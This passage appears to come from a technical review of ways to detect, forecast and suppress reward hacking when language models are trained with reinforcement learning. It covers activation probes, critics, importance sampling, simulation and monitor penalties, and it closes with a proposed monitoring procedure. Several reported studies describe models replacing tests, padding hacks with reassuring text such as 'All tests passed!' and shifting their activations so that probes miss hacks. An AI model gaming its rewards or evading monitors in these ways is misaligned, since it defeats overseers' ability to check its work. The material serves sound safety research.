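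The researcher then tried to produce a less obvious hack by requiring each response to show at least four lines of working. The model could still have written false working that led to the hinted number. Instead, the hack rate stayed close to zero and honest accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Honest reasoning earned reward, and the model seems not to have sampled the disguised hack often enough to learn it. These were single runs of a tiny model on one artificial task, so larger models may well find disguised hacks. Still, a probe or critic is worth comparing with a simple check of the output before anyone concludes that it can forecast hacking.

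### Monitoring while the model writes

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor that produces a hacking probability at every token, described in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary instructions and responses that game a stated scoring rule. A linear classifier turns sparse-autoencoder features from each of the last four layers into a probability. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

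The researchers trained the monitor's classifier on only two versions of each model, one fine-tuned without hacks and one fine-tuned only on hacks. They also tested it on versions whose fine-tuning data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacks. Measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, the monitor's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for versions trained on some hacks. For the version trained without hacks, its labels matched GPT-4o's exactly.

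For Llama, the hacking probability was highest early in the written reasoning and then declined, while for Qwen it rose toward the end. An alarm designed around one model's pattern would work poorly on the other. A critic might vary between models in the same way, so it would need separate tests on each.

These results are weaker evidence of early detection than the monitor's design suggests. The F1 scores come from averages over whole answers, so they don't show how accurate the monitor would be halfway through an answer. The classifier also learned to distinguish two versions of a model, so it may have partly learned differences in style unrelated to hacking. Wilhelm and colleagues didn't follow a policy through reinforcement learning, so their experiment doesn't forecast when hacking will become common.

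### Estimating hacks too rare to count

A hack with a rate of one in a million won't appear in a few thousand sampled responses. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling, a way of producing rare events more often and then correcting for having done so. The researchers trained a copy of the model, called the donor, to write exploits without any reasoning. When the donor was then allowed to reason, its reasoning often leaned toward the exploit. They gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model and let it finish the response. The estimated hack rate is

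$$\hat{h} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts, $y_i$ is the opening used in attempt $i$, and $E_i$ is 1 if the finished response is a hack and 0 otherwise. The original model writes the opening with probability $p(y_i)$, and the donor writes it with probability $q(y_i)$. If the donor writes an opening a thousand times as often as the original model does, a hack that follows it counts as a thousandth of a hack.

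The researchers compared the estimates with hack rates measured by ordinary sampling:

| Checkpoint | Measured hack rate | Estimated hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 6 | $3.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 15 | $4.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 44 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| 76 | 0.35 | 1.4 |

The early estimates are too low by a factor of 60 to about 100,000, and the last one is above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The early estimates are low mainly because most early hacks looked accidental, unlike the donor's openings. A low estimate therefore isn't enough to establish that a run is safe.

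The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The researchers used the slope of the estimates to predict which types of exploit would eventually exceed a hack rate of 10%. The AUC was 0.90 with only the first two checkpoints and 1.00 with the first three. With openings written by Claude, the corresponding AUCs were 0.27 and 0.52.

However, the prediction task was unrealistically easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges. It contained six exploit types that emerged and ten that didn't, giving 60 pairs to rank. Eight of the ten that didn't emerge came from models fine-tuned on other data, so only 12 of the 60 pairs compared exploit types within the same model.

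Importance sampling is still one of the few methods that might give warning before the policy samples a hack. For four complicated exploit types, ordinary sampling produced no hacks before checkpoint 25, but the donor's openings produced some by the first checkpoint. A critic could score the same openings. If it generalized to exploits it had never trained on, a rise in its estimates over training might give a similar warning without the unstable probability ratios.

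### Forecasts made before training

Two groups have forecast hacking before reinforcement learning starts. Deng and colleagues' SimHack predicts when hacking will take over. It represents each training prompt by the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it samples responses from these probabilities, then raises or lowers the probabilities according to the rewards. It also uses real runs to estimate how much a rewarded hack on one prompt changes the hack rate on others.

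The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to forecast the onset of reward hacking for eight training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. For comparison, they ran each recipe five times and used the median onset of those runs to predict the onset in five others. Those predictions were off by 23.5%. SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

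A simulation can predict the onset better than real runs because the onset varies so much between repeats of one recipe. The median of five runs is noisy, whereas SimHack averages out that noise with 100 simulated runs. For one of the eight recipes, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because none of the runs reached the onset and the researchers counted the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

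These forecasts are useful for choosing between training recipes. The team used SimHack to pick four ways of ordering the prompts. In real training, these orderings delayed the onset of reward hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orderings. The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while each run of the larger model took about 49 GPU-hours.

SimHack needs a detector that can already label hacks, and it assumes the new run uses the same prompts and loophole as the reference runs. It also needs the starting model's hack rate on every prompt, which the researchers estimated from 1,024 responses per prompt. A critic would have an advantage only where the loophole is unknown or the detector misses it.

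Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of several loopholes a policy would exploit first. Their graders were language models that compare an answer with a reference solution. Such graders sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of these patterns, the researchers calculated an exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

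$N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the grader accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of the policy's responses and that the grader accepts on 60% of problems has an exposure of about 3 rewarded hacks per step.

The policy adopted at least one of the patterns in 12 of the 36 main GRPO runs. In all 12, it adopted the pattern with the highest exposure first. Ranking the patterns by the grader's acceptance rate alone would have identified that first pattern in 6 runs, and ranking them by the policy's own rate would have done so in 2. The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. In these runs, the policy never adopted a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

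Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model to produce the patterns, because only 19 of about 175,000 responses from the original model contained any of them. Hacking also took hold only on hard prompts. Most responses to these prompts fail, so GRPO gives an accepted hack an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on the easy prompts. This is another reason for a monitor to track hard prompts separately.

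Exposure divided by $N$ is the hack's contribution to the value at the prompt, which the critic estimates. This contribution, written earlier as $ah$, can be tiny, since an exposure of 1.92 adds only 0.0075 to the value. Measuring the two factors directly gives a clearer warning than the critic's estimate, as long as someone knows which patterns to look for.

However, the experiment suggests that a critic would have had time to learn. Each successful pattern had earned reward between 234 and 804 times before the onset, which was an increase of only 5 percentage points in the hack rate. A PPO version of this experiment could show whether a few hundred rewarded examples, spread over many batches, are enough to change a critic's estimates noticeably.

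### Early warning with a reward model

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) studied models about the size of GPT-2 that were trained on a reward model's scores. Some runs used PPO, but with a moving average of past rewards instead of a learned critic. The study compared responses to the same prompt at successive checkpoints and counted a change as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while a Claude judge's score fell. This happened in 127 of 1,920 comparisons, or 6.6%.

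A logistic regression was then fitted to predict these cases from measurements taken at the earlier checkpoint, including scores from two judges, reward-model uncertainty and response length. It had an AUC of 0.821, an average precision of 0.256, a recall of 0.789 and a precision of 0.167. With 30% of the data held out for testing, these figures correspond to about 180 flagged responses, of which 30 were correct and 150 were false alarms. The model missed another eight cases. Reviewing flagged responses would still be more efficient than reviewing random ones, since one in six would be a hack instead of one in 15.

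The AUC probably overstates how well the method would work on a new run. Abahana split the comparisons at random, so the same prompts and training runs appeared in both the training and test data. Hack rates also differed between training settings, from 14.5% in the most aggressive PPO run to zero in the runs without PPO. Based on the paper's counts, ranking comparisons by their setting's overall hack rate alone would give an AUC of about 0.75.

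Some of the rest may come from chance. The strongest predictor of hacking was a high earlier score from the Claude judge, and a low earlier score from the reward model also predicted it. If an unusually high score is partly luck, it will tend to fall next time, and an unusually low one will tend to rise. The study counts a fall in the judge's score combined with a rise in the reward model's score as reward hacking.

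Disagreement between the two judges predicted later hacking only weakly. After the regression controlled for the other measurements, greater disagreement was associated with slightly less hacking. The same was true of the reward model's uncertainty. This gives little support to using disagreement as an early warning, although the measurements are too correlated for the individual effects to mean much.

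### What a critic would have to beat

The methods differ in how early they give a warning, how often they are wrong, and how much information about the hack they require in advance.

| Method | Lead time | False alarms | Prior knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME's questions (Beigi and colleagues) | About 40 steps before a 25% hack rate | Score stays high after gold reward suppresses hacking | Examples of hacks and a gold check |
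| Arithmetic probe | None shown; near chance before the response | Very few on finished responses | Labelled hacks |
| Activation monitor (Wilhelm and colleagues) | Within a response, but accuracy measured on whole answers | None on the version trained without hacks | A version of the model trained to hack |
| Importance sampling (EleutherAI) | From the first two or three checkpoints | None by the third checkpoint, on an easy task | Known exploit types and a donor model |
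| SimHack (Deng and colleagues) | Before training, with an 11.3% error in median onset | No rate reported | A hack detector and reference runs |
| Exposure (Lyu and colleagues) | Before training | One in nine runs with new graders | A list of patterns and access to the grader |
| Logistic regression (Abahana) | One interval between checkpoints | Five of every six alarms | Labelled examples from the same runs |
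| Language-model critic | Untested | Untested | None about the hack |

The lead times aren't directly comparable, because onset means a hack rate of 25% for PRIME and 50% for SimHack, and an increase of 5 percentage points for Lyu and colleagues. A method can appear to give an earlier warning because its threshold for onset is reached later.

Researchers can count how often a known exploit occurs. If a detector that recognizes edited test files can directly measure a hack rate of 1%, a critic's estimate would be useful only if it changed before the rate reached that level or better predicted later hacking. PRIME's comparison at equal hack rates is a good model for testing this. Researchers could group checkpoints by current hack rate and check whether hacking later becomes more frequent in training runs where the critic gave exploit prefixes a high value.

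The critic may have an advantage with exploits that nobody has listed, because it learns from the reward alone. The policy's weights might also give a signal that doesn't need a list. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs that hacked than in clean runs. A fair test would hide the exploit from whoever sets the alarm threshold, and compare the critic with both this kind of signal and the pass rate.

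*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment that could be used for such a test. CHERRL adds known biases to a grader that scores responses against written criteria, so researchers can identify the step at which hacking begins. In the paper, an AI agent also looks for that step in the training logs. Researchers could add a critic's value estimates to those logs and compare the agent's results with and without them to see whether the critic provides any warning that the other measurements don't.

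## What happens when training acts on the signal

A critic's value estimates work best as a warning of reward hacking when training does not reward the policy for avoiding detection. Training can reward this by accident, because its updates reinforce whatever raises the policy's advantage, including text for which the estimates are wrong. Whether the estimates stay reliable therefore depends on how training uses them.

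### The critic as a baseline

In the simplest case, training subtracts the critic's estimate from the final reward and uses the difference as the advantage. The policy's update multiplies this advantage by $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$, the change in parameters that makes token $a$ more likely at state $s$. On average, the critic's estimate contributes nothing to this update:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[V_\phi(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\right] &= V_\phi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} \\
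&= V_\phi(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = V_\phi(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1.

Suppose the policy opens the test file 20% of the time, and the critic's estimate just before that choice is too high by 0.6. Every advantage at that state is then too low by 0.6, whatever the policy does. This error pushes the policy away from opening the file when it opens it, and toward opening it when it doesn't. Each push away is four times as strong but happens a quarter as often, so the pushes cancel out on average.

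The critic's estimate after a token doesn't appear in that token's advantage, so training doesn't directly reward the policy for reaching states that the critic overrates. It still rewards the policy for producing outputs that the grader overrates.

A critic with extra information can also serve as a baseline. *Le Critique* gives a sufficient condition, which is that the extra information is independent of the policy's next token, given the text so far. A reference solution and other responses to the same prompt meet this condition, but later tokens and the response's own reward don't. A developer could therefore show the critic the tests, but not a label marking the finished response as a hack. A separate critic that only monitors could use such labels, because its estimates never enter the policy's update.

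The proof covers only the average update, and an inaccurate critic still makes individual updates noisier. PPO's clipping also makes the cancellation inexact after the first update on a batch, because the sign of the advantage determines which tokens it clips. A critic can be wrong when training doesn't reward fooling it, as its errors on mathematics show.

### Bootstrapping

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage includes the critic's later estimates, which partly replace the actual reward. This is called bootstrapping, and it favors actions that lead to states the critic overrates.

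Suppose a token raises the critic's estimate from 0.3 to 0.8. The policy then ends the response and gets a reward of 0. The prediction errors are +0.5 for the token and −0.8 for the ending, so the token's advantage is $0.5 - 0.8\lambda$. That is +0.5 at $\lambda = 0$, −0.26 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and −0.3 at $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0$, training makes the token more likely even though the response failed.

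The common setting of 0.95 looks safe in this example only because the response ends immediately. If the estimate stays at 0.8 for longer, the failure counts for less:

| Steps until the final reward | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| 10 | +0.50 | +0.02 | −0.30 |
| 100 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.30 |

For most of a long response, then, $\lambda = 0.95$ rewards the critic's mistakes almost as much as $\lambda = 0$ does.

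*SeeUPO* (2026) derives a general limit on this kind of error. If no estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$, the error in the advantage is at most

$$\epsilon\,\frac{1+\gamma-2\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

With discounting, the limit falls toward $\epsilon$ as $\lambda$ approaches 1. Without discounting, it is $2\epsilon$ for every $\lambda$ below 1. Half of that comes from the estimate before the token, which acts as a harmless baseline, and the other half comes from later estimates, which can mislead the policy. With $n$ steps left in the response, the harmful part is at most $\epsilon(1-\lambda^n)$, so $\lambda$ must be very close to 1 to keep it small in a long response.

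Developers have good reasons to bootstrap anyway. In one comparison in *Le Critique*, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to about 0.99989 clearly improved the policy's rewards. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* recommends adjusting $\lambda$ to the length $L$ of each response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

In its tests, $\alpha = 0.4$ best balanced fast learning against overfitting. With that setting, the token in the example above would get a positive advantage anywhere in roughly the first 80% of a long response. The best setting for training the policy may therefore leave the critic's estimates less trustworthy than another setting would.

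The critic's own training limits the damage. Each failed response pulls the estimates for its states toward 0, so the estimate for an overrated state should fall as the policy visits that state more often. This correction is weaker if the critic's target also includes its own earlier estimates. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* found that a critic trained this way soon had an explained variance near 1 against its own target, while the policy's training was still unstable. A monitor should therefore measure explained variance against the actual rewards.

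Exploiting the critic also produces different errors at the last token than exploiting the grader. A policy that learns to reach states the critic overrates gets high estimates followed by low rewards, so these errors are large and negative instead of large and positive.

### Shared trunks and separate probes

If the critic is a separate network, the policy can change the critic's estimate only by writing different text. If the policy and critic share a trunk, each policy update changes the activations that the value head uses, so the estimate for the same text can move. Lambert notes that training normally treats advantages as fixed numbers, so the policy's update can't directly adjust the value estimates to make the advantages larger. With a low $\lambda$, though, activations that inflate later estimates would still lead to larger advantages, and training might reinforce them. No published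 experiment seems to have tested this on a value head.

A probe that sends no gradient into the model is safer because fitting it can't change the policy. If its output also stays out of the reward, training doesn't reward the policy for changing its activations to evade the probe. Ordinary training could still make the probe out of date, but some directions in the activations are quite stable. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) compared a model's activations on pairs of sentences to find a direction associated with taking shortcuts. When they repeated this after reinforcement learning, with and without a loophole, the new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, where 1 means identical.

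### A correctness probe as the reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, shows how quickly a good probe can fail once training rewards its output. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using an exact checker to provide the reward. Afterwards, a linear probe on the model's activations could tell correct from incorrect responses with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 responses raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

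The students then replaced the checker's reward with the probe's score and trained for another 100 steps. The two scores moved roughly together for the first 30 steps, but by the end the probe's average score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99 and the checker's had fallen from 0.57 to 0.32. In a second run, which started from a model with no prior reinforcement learning, the scores diverged almost immediately.

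In the second run, the policy learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct answers. The share of responses containing at least three of seven stock features, such as "step by step" or words like "verified", was 15% after ordinary training and 100% after training on the probe. One response gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68) as a way to make 25, although it equals 84.

The project also describes using the same probe as a baseline. The checker would still provide the reward, and training would subtract the average probe score of the other responses to the same prompt. The proof above shows that this gives the policy no direct reason to fool the probe. But the students didn't train a model this way, so their case for the baseline is only theoretical, while the failure they compare it with was measured.

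They tested two compromises in training. One multiplied the checker's score by the probe's, and the other used the probe to choose four of every eight responses to learn from. Neither led to a collapse, and the small gains in accuracy weren't significant in the more cautious analysis. However, both designs relied on an exact checker. With multiplication, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, however high its probe score. A flawed grader would give a successful hack full marks, and the policy could then earn more by producing hacks that score higher on the probe.

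### Penalties and screening

Developers are more likely to use a detector to discourage hacks than to use it as the whole reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested the first use on Qwen3-4B in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In their main environment, the model could replace the tests on Python problems by defining its own `run_tests` function. As in SimHack, the reward was 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing the tests. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in all ten training runs.

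The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor. A penalty subtracts 3 from the reward of each flagged response. Screening leaves flagged responses out of the advantage calculation, so the policy learns nothing from them.

An earlier version of the benchmark, from 2025, gave encouraging results in three 200-step runs per method. A penalty from a probe trained on hacks of this kind kept the hack rate at zero. Hacking occurred in one of the three runs screened with the same probe and in two of the three screened with a language-model judge. With a monitor given the true labels, both the penalty and screening kept hacking below 1%.

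The new study used ten runs of 400 steps, and the results were much worse. It trained its standard probe on examples of deception from other tasks. At its usual threshold, the probe caught about half of the hacks in a test set. In most runs with a penalty from this probe, the model still learned to hack.

The policy began with hacks the probe already missed. Once hacking was common, the policy's activations also changed so that the probe missed more of them. Wong and colleagues ran the same responses through the trained model and the starting model, and the probe's score was on average 0.24 lower on the trained model's activations. The change was concentrated around the layer the probe monitored. The probe sent no gradient into the policy, so the penalty alone was enough to cause the change. A value probe would probably face the same problem if its output affected the reward.

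Penalties from a judge also failed in most runs. The policy learned to surround its hacks with reassuring text. An explanation followed the code in 29% of hacks, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, and some hacks printed "All tests passed!". In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training dropped by 30–34%, so a second judge may not reveal the problem.

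Screening with the probe prevented the change in activations, but some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, screening was no better than a penalty.

Screening was unreliable even with perfect labels. In four of ten runs, the model learned to hack although screening had removed every successful hack from the updates. The labels didn't count a response as a hack if it replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so such responses kept their full reward and reinforced replacing the tests. Screening didn't counteract this, because a screened response has no effect on the model, whereas a penalized one lowers the reward for hacking.

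### How accurate a monitor has to be

A penalty can fail even if the policy never learns to evade the monitor. Suppose a monitor is right with probability $a$ on both hacks and honest attempts, and that the policy solves a problem honestly with probability $q$. If all code compiles and every hack passes the rigged tests, the expected rewards are

$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 3a, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3q - 3(1-a)$$

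Honest work earns more reward than hacking only if the monitor's accuracy $a$ is greater than $1 - q/2$, where $q$ is the model's success rate. At a success rate of 20%, about where the model started, the monitor has to be more than 90% accurate. At 49%, the rate on the easiest set of problems in the study, about 76% is enough. This fits another of the study's results. With no monitor, the model learned to hack in only 60% of runs on the easiest set, compared with 100% on the standard set. Wu and Tang also found that hacking began sooner when they limited how many correct responses the policy could learn from.

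A penalty of 6 would reduce the required accuracy at a 20% success rate from 90% to 70%. But with larger penalties, the policy can end up learning mainly from the monitor. When the researchers used a penalty of up to 6 that grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless responses that avoided the penalty, including one that just printed "Hello, world!".

How well a monitor suppresses hacking also depends on whether its mistakes follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made mistakes at random. These suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because the policy had no pattern to exploit. A critic's mistakes aren't random. If training penalized surprising rewards, for example, the policy could avoid the penalty with hacks that look like good work early on, since the critic's value estimate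 would already be high before the reward arrived.

Better designs did help in two other environments. Wong and colleagues made the monitors flag more responses, used easier problems, and used either a stronger judge or screening by a probe. In a medical chat task, both kinds of monitor reduced agreement with patients' wrong suggestions to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task of writing short biographies, the judge stopped the model from padding them with invented facts, but the probe reduced such padding by only 9 percentage points.

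### Lowering the reward for shortcuts

Wu and Tang had more success with a signal from the policy's activations. They let models rewrite the test function on programming problems, and used the shortcut direction described above to score each response. They standardized the scores within each group of 16 responses to the same prompt. (The paper says that the score comes from the last token of the prompt. That would give every response in a group the same score, so it presumably comes from the response.) If a response's standardized score $z$ was above zero, their more effective method changed its reward $r$ to

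$$r' = r\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\operatorname{sigmoid}(z)\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The table shows the results with $\alpha = 2$, alongside a penalty from a Claude model acting as judge:

| Model | Hack rate, no intervention | Judge penalty | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | Not tested | 18.1% |
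| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | Not tested | 16.0% |

Phi-4-mini also kept most of its coding ability. It solved 12.0% of the test problems when it couldn't change the tests, compared with 1.2% after training with no intervention and 15.2% after training without the loophole.

The paper calls the method a discount, but at $\alpha = 2$ it is a penalty. The sigmoid of a positive number is more than 0.5, so every positive reward with an above-average shortcut score becomes negative. A hack that earned 3.5 and has $z = 1$ would now get about −1.6. At $\alpha = 1$ it would get about 0.9, still more than the 0.5 for a failed attempt. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hack rate was 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ and 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$.

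The method still left a lot of hacking. The score is relative, so when all 16 responses to a prompt are hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full reward. Wu and Tang's evidence that the shortcut direction is stable comes only from runs that didn't penalize it. Their runs were also half as long as those in Wong and colleagues' newer study, so the policy had less time to learn to evade the score.

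None of these experiments had a critic. In a PPO run, the critic would learn to predict the reward minus any penalty, so it would lower its estimates for hacks that the monitor catches. This could make the critic useful for checking the monitor, though nobody seems to have tried it. With the rewards Wong and colleagues used, the true value of an exploit prefix that always leads to a successful hack is 3.5 minus 3 times the chance that the monitor flags it. If that value rose from 0.8 to 2.6, the chance of being flagged would have fallen from 90% to 30%.

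### A monitoring procedure

The evidence suggests that a monitor should use the critic's estimates to choose what people review, and that the estimates should be kept out of the reward.

A team can choose about 500 fixed states before training and record the critic's estimates for them every ten steps. Some should be plain prompts, and others should be points partway through saved responses, especially where the policy opens a test file, edits one or changes how the tests run. Because the text is fixed, a change in an estimate can't come from a change in what the policy wrote. The estimate for a single state is too inaccurate to act on, so the team should average over groups of similar states. Edits to ordinary files can serve as a comparison, since honest improvement should raise the estimates for those too. The team should occasionally replace some of the states with newer ones, because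 the critic may become less accurate on text that the policy no longer writes.

When the estimates for one group jump, the next step is to check whether the expected reward has really changed. In about 20 recent responses, the policy can write eight continuations from just before the suspicious step and eight from just after it. If an edit to a test file raises the pass rate from about 30% to nearly 100%, the expected reward did rise, but the edit could still be legitimate.

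A gold grader should then score these continuations, and people should read some that pass the training grader but fail the gold one. If there is no gold grader, people have to judge the passing continuations themselves. They should also read a few random responses from the same batch to see what the critic misses.

If the responses turn out to be hacks, pause the run before adding any penalty. Closing the loophole removes the reward for hacking without teaching the policy to hide it. Training should restart from a checkpoint saved before the hack spread, because a policy that has learned a hack can return to it quickly, as it did in the PRIME experiments. If nobody can close the loophole, a penalty or screening may be the only option left. At least one detector of a different kind should then stay out of training, to show whether the policy is learning evasion. (Restarting until the alarm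 stays quiet also favours runs that the alarm misses, but much less strongly than a penalty at every step would.)

The table gives rough costs for a 400-step run with 512 responses per step and 8,000 tokens per response, assuming that every check finds something to investigate:

| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring fixed states | 500 states of 4,000 tokens, every ten steps | Reading about 5% as many tokens as the policy writes |
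| Writing continuations | 320 continuations of 4,000 tokens per check | About 3% more writing |
| Human reading | Ten responses per check, six minutes each | 40 hours over the run |
| False alarm | 64 GPUs idle for three hours | 192 GPU-hours |

Checking agents takes more resources, because every continuation needs a copy of the files and tools as they were at that point. Testing the alarm first on a small model with a planted loophole would make sense. Each training run by Wong and colleagues took about 8–12 GPU-hours.

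If a run has no critic, developers could train one just for monitoring. It would learn from responses and rewards that the run already produces, so no extra responses would be needed. But a critic as large as the policy would roughly double the computation spent on updates, and *Le Critique* notes that critics need their own GPUs. A smaller critic, or one trained on only some of the responses, would use less computation but might be less accurate.

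A value probe on the policy's activations takes much less computation, even when it is refit every few steps, and the rewards provide its training labels. It would have to estimate value partway through a response, which the probe in POISE doesn't do. Wilhelm and colleagues' activation monitor gives a hacking score at every token, but it needs examples of hacks to train on. The remaining option is to skip value estimates and sample continuations before and after every edit to a test file. With 16 continuations per edit, each 4,000 tokens long, checking 100 edits would take about 6.4 million tokens, about one and a half times as many as the policy writes in a training step.
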